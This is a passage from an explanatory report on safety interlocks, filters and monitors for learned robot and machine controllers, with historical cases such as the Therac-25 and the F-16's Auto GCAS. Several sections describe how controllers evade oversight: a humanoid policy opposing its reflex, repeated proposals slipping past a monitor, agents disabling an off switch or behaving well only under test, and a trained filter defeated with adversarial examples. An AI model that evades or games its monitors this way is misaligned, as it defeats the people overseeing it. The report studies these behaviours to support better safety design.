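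Standards for robots that actively balance themselves are still being written. ISO's safety requirements for industrial robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, were still a committee draft in June 2026. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) includes a chapter on stability. A humanoid's fallback might be to stand still, kneel or lower itself to the ground. Each of these needs working motors, balance sensors and software, so the interlock becomes much more complicated than a switch that cuts the power.

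A fallback also has to be strong enough. Al-Eryani studied simulated mobile phone networks in which a learned controller distributes traffic among cells, the areas that individual antennas serve. In one test, an attacker's phones generated real extra traffic in one cell. The fallback coped with 2 additional sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor measured the traffic correctly and switched to the fallback at the right time, but the fallback could not shed load fast enough. Al-Eryani therefore requires the fallback to have more control over the system than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it cannot undo what the controller has done.

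A predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe over the next few steps, and the search can fail. In simulations by Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, a standard predictive filter guarded a cart with a pole balanced on top. Under strong disturbances, its solver found no safe sequence and the filter stopped working. *Physical AI* therefore lists a fallback for failed calculations among a filter's basic requirements.

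### Fixed, frozen or still learning

An interlock can be a trained neural network, provided engineers freeze it and store it where the controller's training program cannot write. It is then as safe from further training as a hand-written rule, but engineers can know less about how it will behave. A frozen network has errors that nobody has listed, and a controller that trains against it may learn to exploit them.

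People can read and check a hand-written rule, but its numbers may be wrong. Nesti and colleagues had to set the rover's speed limits by experiment because its wheels slipped on the corridor floor. The braking rule can also become wrong when the road changes, even if the rule stays the same. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², an interlock that acts at 29 metres with a 200-millisecond delay lets the car hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

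Yin and colleagues tried to combine learning with proof. Their filter was a small optimisation problem whose parameters were trained by trial and error. That form is much easier to analyse mathematically than an ordinary neural network. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which the simulated cart and pole broke a safety limit. The researchers added a random disturbance to the controller's commands, with an average of 5 or 8 against a force limit of 10.

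| Filter | Balancing in place, disturbance 5 | Balancing in place, disturbance 8 | Following a moving target, disturbance 5 | Following a moving target, disturbance 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67% | 85.31% | 23.31% | 97.33% |
| Standard predictive filter, built from equations | 0% | Solver failed | 68.08% | Solver failed |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.37% | 9.56% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Learned optimisation problem | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

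With a moving target and the smaller disturbance, the standard filter was worse than no filter, even though engineers wrote every part of it and training could not change it. It used a simplified linear model of the cart, while the simulated cart followed the full nonlinear equations. Yin and colleagues also blame its short planning horizon, which let it choose actions that were safe for a few steps but led to states it could not escape.

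The learned filter's perfect score comes from 100 simulated episodes per setting. Yin and colleagues offer a mathematical test that can prove a filter safe for every command a controller might send, but it covers only linear systems, and the cart and pole system is nonlinear. The test also requires the filter to solve its optimisation problem exactly, although about ten rounds of approximation were enough in practice. It also needs the system's equations, even though learning can produce a good filter without them.

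*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) presents a robot reflex that keeps learning together with the controller it guards. A robot arm had to push a peg through a maze by touch alone, and a contact force above 30 newtons counted as a safety violation. One network chose movements of up to 3 centimetres. A second estimated the risk at every small step of each movement. If the estimate passed a threshold, the second network interrupted the movement and a third steered the arm away. An earlier method by the same group checked the risk only once per movement, before it began.

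Frequent checks helped considerably. Over 500 training attempts, Bresa averaged 166 violations and 82 successes across 12 repetitions, compared with 271 violations and 11 successes for the earlier method. The best trained version completed 196 of 200 simulated runs, with two violations. After more training, a physical arm completed all ten runs without a violation, but ten runs are too few to rule out a true violation rate as high as 26%.

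Bresa copies a reflex's speed and power to interrupt, but not its independence from learning. During training, all three networks update from the same experience, and nothing prevents an update from lowering the estimated risk of a dangerous movement. The network that estimates risk also has to learn from violations, which ended a third of the training attempts. The researchers used the networks on the physical arm without further training, so the reflex no longer changed, but nobody had verified it.

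Learning has an advantage in this task because the arm has to touch the walls, and no simple rule separates useful contact from dangerous contact. A designer could keep the learned risk estimate as an early warning and back it up with a fixed force limit that the network cannot raise.

### Replacing the controller

Companies often retrain and replace learned controllers, and would like to avoid repeating the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Wan and colleagues worked out when skipping this step is justified. They started from a common practice that does not justify skipping it.

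Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action separately and wrongly passes 5% of unsafe ones. That may sound tolerable, but many controllers simply make another proposal when the monitor rejects one. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. A controller can therefore get an unsafe proposal approved through repeated attempts, without trying to deceive the monitor. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 5% however many proposals the controller makes. In the worst case, where no two errors overlap, at least one of 20 proposals is certain to be approved.

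Wan and colleagues' remedy is to work out the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the controller's proposals, and to limit the chance that the set contains even one unsafe action. For the car, the set might be "any braking of at least 4 m/s²". The controller can then try as often as it likes, because every action it could get through is already in the set. They prove that, for any controller,

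P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range that the monitor treats as possible. Σε is the sum, over all decisions, of the chance that the monitor miscalculates that range. η is the remaining risk in the design itself, including the fallback. Σε grows quickly, since an error chance of 0.01% per decision adds up to 10% over 1,000 decisions. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation, which reduces Σε to zero.

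The formula does not include the controller, so the limit still holds if engineers retrain the controller or replace it, even with a hostile one. A worse controller makes the fallback act more often, which reduces performance but not safety. The proof requires that the controller has no other route to the actuator and that the state estimate, the calculation of permitted actions and the fallback do not change. It also assumes that someone has already found the safe actions and a reliable fallback, which is often the hardest part.

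These requirements are easy to break without noticing. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's safety zones narrow at the sides, because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. A replacement network without that limit would need a new safety case for the sides, although the interlock would be unchanged. Similarly, a monitor's error rate measured on one controller's journeys may not hold for another controller that takes the machine to different places.

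Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can do when its sensors cannot tell two states apart. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other. Let β be the chance that the monitor forbids the action in the safe state, α the chance that it lets a dangerous action through in the other, and δ a measure of how different the sensor readings are, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

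α + β + δ ≥ 1

If a monitor's readings are identically distributed in the safe and dangerous states, and it allows the action 95% of the time when the action is safe, then α, the probability that it allows the action when it is dangerous, is at least 95%. If the total variation distance δ between the two distributions is 0.2, α is still at least 75%. More computing power does not lower these bounds. The designers can install a better sensor, make the dangerous state impossible, or permit only actions that are safe in both states. If there are no such actions, the interlock has to use its fallback.

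### False measurements

Sensor errors are worse when an attacker chooses them. Al-Eryani's simulated phone network had six cells in a ring and eight measurements. Phones, which an attacker might own, reported six of the measurements, and trusted counters inside the base stations provided the other two. A fallback took over when a monitor estimated that the load was approaching its limit.

If an overload showed up in only four measurements, an attacker who controlled two of them could hide it completely. The attacker makes those two look normal, while the other two still look abnormal. The monitor cannot tell which pair is false, because either explanation involves two false measurements. When a monitor accepted the harmless explanation, the load passed the limit at step 16 and reached almost 53 times the limit, and the fallback never took over in 30 steps.

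A more cautious monitor assumes the worst state that fits the measurements. Under the same attack, it switched to the fallback at step 13, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit. The system stayed safe, but the attacker could still interrupt normal service at will by pushing the load close enough to the switching point to force the fallback.

Trusted sensors help more than better calculations. With two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one false measurement. With three, it could tolerate all six phone measurements being false, because the counters alone were enough to work out the load in every cell. The number three applies only to this simulated ring, but in other machines too, the other sensors' readings do not matter if the interlock's own sensors are sufficient. The attack also requires an accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the monitor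 detected the false measurements in 92% of trials.

Agreement between sources is a poor substitute for a trusted sensor. Al-Eryani tested a monitor, proposed for supervising learned agents in phone networks, that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched. Each agent accurately reported what it had inferred from false measurements. The reports remained consistent, so no agent's score fell below 0.48, and the load rose to 35 times the limit. When only one agent was wrong, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. The monitor could therefore detect disagreement but not an error that all the agents shared.

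## Can a learned controller adapt its way around a fixed reflex?

A fixed interlock can lose much of its effect because training changes the controller that acts alongside it. In the Unitree G1 humanoid, for example, the contact reflex reaches the motors without passing through the policy, and training never alters it. The policy still cancelled part of the reflex until the engineers hid it from the policy.

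### A policy that worked against the reflex

Wang and colleagues put patches of pressure-sensitive fabric on the parts of the robot that most often hit things, such as its elbows, knees and wrists. A program detects a collision within 5 milliseconds by finding a compact group of sensors whose readings rise together, since vibration of the fabric alone spreads more widely. Another program then calculates, in less than 4 milliseconds, a pose that moves the struck point away without tipping the robot over.

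In a test of how much this speed matters, the robot swung an arm down onto a box, first with no added delay and then with an extra 20 milliseconds, about the longest a touch signal would have to wait for the policy's next update. The delay raised the first peak of force from 14.25 to 21.64 newtons. It also more than doubled the impulse, which is the force added up over the time of contact, from 0.1225 to 0.2632 newton-seconds. Without the delay, the arm was already pulling back while the force was still building, so this reflex, unlike the pupil's, is fast enough to change the outcome of a sudden event.

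On a fixed robot arm, a reflex can briefly take over from the main controller. A walking robot would fall if a reflex did this, because the robot relies on its policy for balance. Wang and colleagues therefore let the reflex and the policy command the same joints at the same time, much as light and arousal act on the same motor neurons in the pupil's circuit.

The policy conflicts with the reflex because training rewarded it for staying close to a planned movement and taught it to recover from sudden shoves. When the reflex jerks an arm away, the joint sensors register a deviation from the plan, and the policy corrects it by pushing the arm back towards the obstacle.

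The table compares the complete system with two versions that each lack one part of the training. The compensation score is positive when the policy opposes the reflex and negative when it reinforces it. Withdrawal is the average distance between the struck point and the obstacle from 0.2 to 1 second after contact.

| Version | Compensation score | Withdrawal | Trials survived | Impulse in the first 0.1 s |
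|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | −9.1% | 11.06 cm | 99.2% | 3.42 N s |
| Policy trained with the reflex, but not hidden from it | 29.7% | 6.74 cm | 99.2% | 4.22 N s |
| Policy trained without the reflex | 25.0% | 5.65 cm | 82.0% | 4.34 N s |

Training with the reflex taught the policy to keep the robot going, but not to avoid interfering with the reflex. When Wang and colleagues trained the policy with the reflex visible to it, it opposed the reflex about as strongly as a policy trained without one. The withdrawal was 39% smaller than in the complete system, and the impulse was 23% larger.

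Ordinary tests that counted only falls and repeat collisions would have missed this. The robot survived as many trials as it did with the complete system, and it hit the same obstacle again slightly less often (58.3% of trials against 59.4%). Testers have to measure the interlock's own effect to discover that a controller is cancelling it.

### Hiding the reflex from the policy

The remedy is to adjust both the position reading the policy receives and the command it sends. Suppose the policy is holding an elbow at 30 degrees and the reflex moves it to 20, an offset of −10. Without a correction, the policy would read 20 degrees and push back toward the planned 30. The software therefore subtracts the offset from the reading, so the policy reads 20 − (−10) = 30 degrees and keeps commanding 30. The software then adds the offset to that command, so the motor receives 30 + (−10) = 20 degrees.

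In symbols, with Δq for the offset:

reading = true position − Δq

motor command = policy's output + Δq

This was not enough on its own. The reflex also changes how the robot moves afterwards, and Wang and colleagues found that the policy still compensated in a less direct way. They therefore added a training penalty that grows with the squared difference between the policy's output and the output it would have given if no reflex had occurred.

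The policy still receives separate inputs for which patch was hit, from what direction and how large the reflex offset is, because it has to walk the robot away from the obstacle afterwards. The penalty discourages it from using that information to undo the withdrawal.

The solution works, but it leaves the reflex dependent on the policy's training. If someone later retrained the policy without the penalty, it could start opposing the reflex again, even if the reflex's code hadn't changed. The reflex has its own pathway but not final control of the motors, so the policy can weaken it, as the frontal eye field can weaken the pupil's response. A fixed limit on how far the policy can push against a withdrawal in the first tenth of a second would protect the reflex more reliably, though it might impair balance.

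### What different training methods learn from an override

When the reflex acted, the G1's policy opposed it. A controller could also learn to avoid situations that trigger an interlock. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that whether a controller learns this depends on the training algorithm.

They start from the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. This model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. To it they add one function:

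P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without an interlock, it equals the probability that the policy chooses a. An interlock can change it to almost anything, and can even make it depend on what the policy would do in other states, for example if a supervisor tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

A small example shows why the algorithm matters. A robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 5 steps, but half the time a supervisor halts the robot for good after 3. A detour of 7 steps avoids the supervisor. The average scores are

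direct route: ½ × (10 − 5) + ½ × (−3) = 1

detour: 10 − 7 = 3

Some algorithms try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, make random changes to a policy and build on the successful ones, so they would settle on the detour.

Q-learning would not learn to take the detour. It learns a value for each action in each state by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best action in the next state. After three steps on the direct route, the best action is to walk on, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Halts do not reduce this value, because each halt is recorded as the robot stopping, and the algorithm updates only the value of stopping. At the start, the estimated value of the direct route is therefore 8 − 3 = 5, against 3 for the detour, so the robot keeps taking the direct route and being halted.

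A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually executes instead of the best one. Half the time that action is stopping, which is worth nothing, so the position after three steps is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4. The direct route is then worth 4 − 3 = 1, and Sarsa takes the detour. Langlois and Everitt also describe "virtual Sarsa", which uses the action the policy would have chosen without the override and so, like Q-learning, ignores the halt.

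Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already proved the result for Q-learning and interruptions in 2016. They wanted agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption, and they defined a learner as safely interruptible if it eventually finds the policy that would be best without any further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this definition. Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa meet it, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extended the result from interruptions to overrides in general.

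The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. Occasional halts allow this, but a safety filter that always blocks a dangerous action does not. Q-learning then cannot learn the value of the blocked action, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Whether a controller learns to avoid its interlock can also depend on whether the software records the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed. Suppose the software records "walk on" whenever the policy proposed it, even if the supervisor halted the robot. Walking on is then worth only 4 on average, and Q-learning takes the detour too.

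The incentive to avoid an interlock also depends on how often it acts. If the supervisor halts the robot with probability p, the direct route is worth 5 − 8p, which falls below 3 only when p exceeds a quarter. Even a reward maximiser has little reason to avoid an interlock that rarely acts, unless each intervention greatly reduces its reward.

### Avoiding the danger or avoiding the detector

The detour can be a good outcome. If the supervisor halts robots because the direct route crosses a slippery bridge, designers should want the robot to avoid the bridge. But if the detour crosses the same bridge out of the supervisor's sight, the robot has learned to evade its interlock. Both detours earn the same score, so the algorithm cannot learn from the reward which one the designers want. The designers have to make sure that the interlock covers every route to the danger.

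Having the supervisor cover both routes also removes the incentive to take the detour. If it halts half the robots after three steps there too, the detour is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0, and the direct route is better again.

Langlois and Everitt tested their theory with a supervisor that could be fooled. A simulated learner chose between doing a task in a simulator and doing it in reality, but one time in ten it ended up in the one it hadn't chosen. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulator and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1 and 3. Before each real attempt, the supervisor checked what the policy would do in the simulator. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the attempt, for a penalty of 3 points.

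The results were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Usually chooses | In the simulator | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |
| Sarsa | Simulator | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, aborted | 0.6 |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, aborted | −2.6 |

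A policy that chose reality and did the task in both places would have averaged 1.8. Evolution strategies beat that average by behaving well only in the test. Policies that passed the test scored higher and survived, so this required no plan to deceive. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its terrible score, because its failure makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

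This supervisor judged the policy by its behaviour in a different situation. A good safety filter avoids this weakness by checking the action the machine is about to take.

They also used two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, but Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not.

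In the other grid world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The ranking was reversed here, as Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and the other two algorithms avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act, because both change the executed action. To get the right behaviour in both cases, designers have to decide, for each kind of change, whether to record it as an override or as part of the environment.

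If the interlock is itself learned, the controller has another way around it. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent defeated a trained filter by learning to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a neural network to make mistakes.

### What today's policy-gradient training resembles

Engineers now train many robot policies, including the G1's, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that directly adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. When engineers put an interlock in the training loop, they usually treat it as part of the environment. PPO then uses the action the policy proposed and the reward that followed the action the robot executed. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid this way, so that the robot's policy adapts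 to the interlock.

Of the cases above, this is closest to the reward maximiser. In the route example, PPO would average 1 on the direct route and 3 on the detour, so it would come to favour the detour if it tried both often enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* likewise lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

The resemblance is not exact, because PPO improves a policy in small steps from what it happens to try and may never discover a complicated evasion. Record-keeping also affects the outcome. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, with an override that tended to execute whatever action the policy considered unlikely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, while evolution strategies reached 0.55 by learning to prefer the wrong action. They left an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later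 work.

Another option is to treat the override as part of the policy instead of part of the environment. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that overridden steps then contribute nothing to the policy's update. The robot still has an incentive to detour, because it chooses its route before any override and the algorithm learns from that choice. Treating the override this way can also leave the policy unreliable in the states where overrides are most common.

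### When unsafe proposals cost nothing

A filter can also remove the training signal that would improve a controller. In the stopping example, when the car is 35 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s². If the policy outputs coasting, or braking at 1 or 3 m/s², the filter replaces that output with 4. The car behaves identically and receives the same reward in each case, so training does not favour braking at 3 over coasting.

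Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with a filter that picks the closest safe action. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the algorithm has to learn its effects from experience. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. For the car, the executed action would not change, so the learning signal vanishes. Aliasing therefore does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, but with suitable corrections that approach can match or beat the first.

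The usual correction is a penalty proportional to how far the filter has to change the action. The penalty for coasting would then be four times the penalty for braking at 3 m/s², because the filter has to add 4 m/s² of braking instead of 1. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents trained with such penalties often do better than agents trained with a fixed penalty or none.

As a side effect, the penalty gives the controller a reason to avoid the filter. In the route example, an extra penalty of 2 points per halt would lower the direct route's average from 1 to 0, making the detour even more attractive. If a filter's sensors have a blind spot, penalizing corrections strengthens the controller's incentive to exploit it.

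Avoiding an interlock can also make a machine useless. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander with an emergency stop that acts if the craft descends too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid the stop, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, so it never broke the rule but didn't land either.

They explain this by the number of policies that avoid every stop. If the stop acts whenever the controller departs from the best action, only one policy avoids it. If the stop acts only on one dangerous action in one state, a vast number of policies avoid it, and most of them may be poor. Safety interlocks are usually of the second kind, since they specify only what the machine must not do. Pronovost and colleagues solve the problem by also penalising departures from an earlier policy with some landing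 skill. Rewarding a successful landing would help as well, but in their setting the true reward is unknown.

### Policies that depend on their filter

If a filter catches every mistake, a policy may never learn to avoid mistakes itself. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal on a flat surface without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter used a control barrier function, as the braking car's did.

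They trained four policies with PPO, each in 4,096 parallel simulations. One had the filter during training, one had a penalty for unsafe proposals, one had both and one had neither. The penalty increased with how far a proposal exceeded the limit set by the filter's rule and how much the filter had to change the proposal. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
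|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did almost perfectly while the filter was running. Without it, the policy failed more often than one that had never had a filter, probably because the unfiltered policy had crashed during training and lost points for it, while the filtered one had not. The gap of 12.7 percentage points is too large to come from the random draw of test layouts, though another training run might give a somewhat different gap.

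Adding the penalty removed most of the policy's dependence on the filter, because unsafe proposals were now penalized even when the filter corrected them. If the filter were out of action in 1% of runs, the failure rate of the policy trained with the filter alone would rise from 1.2% to about 1.8%. That increase is nearly ten times as large as the one for the policy also trained with the penalty, whose failure rate would rise from 1.0% to about 1.06%.

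Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter after training, partly because noisy sensors make it hard to run on a real humanoid. Their G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 centimetres high without it. But in the simulated task, the best policy failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts without the filter and in 10 with it. Training a policy to be safer is useful as a second safeguard, but these figures don't support removing the filter.

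### Does a perfect filter cost any performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite worry, that a filter kept in place will hold a policy back forever. It proves that a perfect filter will not. Such a filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action counts as safe if it keeps the system in the largest possible safe set.

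The main idea of the proof is that the best score behind the filter equals the best score of any safe policy. A policy that proposes only safe actions earns the same reward with or without the filter, because the filter never changes its actions. Any other policy executes only safe actions when run behind the filter, so some safe policy could have earned the same reward. An algorithm that would normally find the best policy therefore still finds the best one behind the filter, and the system stays safe throughout training.

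Under these conditions, a reward maximiser can adapt to a perfect filter without harm, because no sequence of proposals can get it into an unsafe state. The supervisor in the route example was not a perfect filter, since it halted robots at random, whether or not it was safe to keep walking.

The theorem is also consistent with the dependence that Yang and colleagues found. It concerns only the executed actions, so a policy can be optimal behind a filter even if it constantly proposes actions that would cause crashes. Their filter-only policy came close to this.

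The claim that filtering doesn't reduce performance is relative to the best safe policy, which may earn less reward than an unsafe one. In one test with *FAITH*, a simulated humanoid had to follow walking commands while keeping out of areas that people might occupy. It stayed out in 99.95% of trials with the filter and 80.37% without it, and the filtered policy earned 97% of the unfiltered policy's reward. Some of the missing 3% may be reward that any safe policy would lose by walking around those areas.

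### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet. A filter that is too strict can rule out the best safe policy. In the route example without the supervisor, wrongly blocking the direct route would reduce the best possible score from 5 to 3. With a filter that is too lenient, training can favour the unsafe actions it fails to block. If the filter overlooks an unsafe 4-step shortcut, a reward maximiser takes it because it scores 6, more than any safe route.

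Oh and colleagues approximated a perfect filter in two ways and tested both on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. One used a neural network to estimate whether each state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. The other used simulation to check that a backup manoeuvre would still work after the proposed action, and it had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Policies trained with the filters scored at least as well as those trained without one, and on one task the simulation-based filter also made learning faster.

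That success depended on an easy fallback, because the car is safe once it stops. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested harder cases, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated two-legged walker, without giving the filter the equations of motion. Their system learned a model of the machine and trained a filter to avoid both failures and states the model could not predict well.

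The filter reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods tested, but a similar learner without a filter consistently performed better at the tasks. The filter probably blocked some safe actions because the model's predictions about them were uncertain, which a perfect filter would not do. The unfiltered learner may also have gained from taking risks, so it is unclear how much the filter itself reduced performance.

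The theorem also assumes that every run starts in the safe set, but real machines can be knocked out of it. In another simulated test, Zhang and colleagues pushed the humanoid near a protected area, sometimes so hard that it could not both keep its balance and stay out. In those cases, their filter chose the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot fell away from the area instead of into it. With the filter, the robot stayed out in 85.45% of trials, compared with 21.53% without it, but its average reward fell from 123.2 to 80.0. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of their learned filter.

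Another assumption is that the machine's behaviour and the rewards stay the same over time. A wet road changes how the car behaves, which makes the filter too lenient until someone updates it.

Finally, the machine has to use the same filter after training as during it. Removing the filter can leave the machine with a policy that never learned to be safe, and adding a filter that is new to the policy can make it perform worse. On one Safety Gymnasium task, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without letting it adapt to the filter and then ran it with the filter on. Its average score was 8.96, compared with 19.20 for a policy that had trained with the filter, and it was safe in 98.44% of trials instead of 100%. The scores varied widely between the three training runs, but the drop was large. Tightening an interlock on a machine already in use is therefore likely to make the machine perform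 worse until engineers retrain the controller, and this may tempt its operators to loosen the interlock again.

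## What happened where industries kept, removed or locked in fixed interlocks?

People can loosen, remove or switch off an interlock they find troublesome. Designers can also build an automatic mechanism that is hard to stop when it is wrong. Aviation, radiotherapy and self-driving cars provide well-documented cases. These cases help explain how interlocks fail in service and why people get rid of them, but they are poor evidence on whether a learned controller would evade its interlock, because in most of them the main controller was a person or ordinary software.

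### An F-16 that pulls itself up

Many fighter pilots have died by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground after they fainted, became disoriented or fixated on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over the controls to prevent these crashes.

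Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and predicts where the aircraft is heading. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times normal gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre. In robotics terms, Auto GCAS is a safety filter with a known backup manoeuvre and a human as the main controller.

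A rough calculation shows how long it can wait. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path upwards along a curve with a radius of

200² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres

The aircraft then loses 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before it flies level. It loses another 100 metres for each second it spends rolling its wings level. A pilot who pulls up at a gentler 3 g needs about 273 metres for the pull alone, so must start earlier. By the time the system acts, a pilot who was awake and meant to pull up would usually have done so.

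The late trigger is deliberate. Air Combat Command, which runs much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists among the design rules that the system should act only when a ground collision would otherwise happen. Fighter pilots dive steeply and fly low on purpose, and they would have good reason to disable a system that kept interrupting them.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system saved two pilots within four months of entering service, the first in a steep strafing dive. Lockheed Martin describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system rolled his aircraft upright and began to pull up. He woke during the recovery and pulled harder.

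*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory (AFRL) that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Its page lists the system's June 2019 arrival on the F-35 as a future event, so even this higher count covers less than five years. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the fleet's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk.

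Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Its stored map of the ground does not include other aircraft, so it cannot prevent mid-air collisions. Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system for those.

### The Therac-25 and its missing hardware

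The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target, which turned the beam into X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. The great danger was that the strong beam might reach a patient with no target in the way.

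AECL's earlier models used software mainly to make manual operation more convenient. In the Therac-25, software ran the whole machine and did most of the safety checking, and AECL left out many of the earlier hardware interlocks, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports that hospitals liked the computer because it set up treatments faster than a person could. The machine entered service in 1983 and treated thousands of patients without a reported problem until June 1985.

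Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses from the machine by January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. *Example of Therac-25* describes one of them. An operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The metal target moved out of the way, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The machine displayed an error, which the operator took to mean that it had delivered no dose, and the operator fired the beam again. The patient, Ray Cox, died months later from radiation burns.

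The older Therac-20 contained the same software flaws, but its hardware interlocks mechanically prevented overdoses, according to Technocrawler (2012), a blog. Its good record was therefore evidence that the software was safe with interlocks, but little evidence of whether it was safe without them. A safety filter hid the same weakness in Yang and colleagues' simulated agent, which did well only while the filter was on.

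AECL's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 did not include the software, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, and when problems began, investigators looked only at the hardware. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines in September 1985. That December, a woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin. The hospital continued her treatment, and nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until after later accidents.

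In 1987 AECL announced changes that included a new hardware circuit to measure the radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit responded to the dangerous beam itself, whatever had caused it, so it could work even if some bugs had not been found.

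Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. In her later article, *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later*, she warns that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. A hardware switch gives little independent protection if it needs a command from the program it is supposed to guard against.

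### Uber's test car and the brakes it came with

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, but that system was off whenever Uber's driving system was on.

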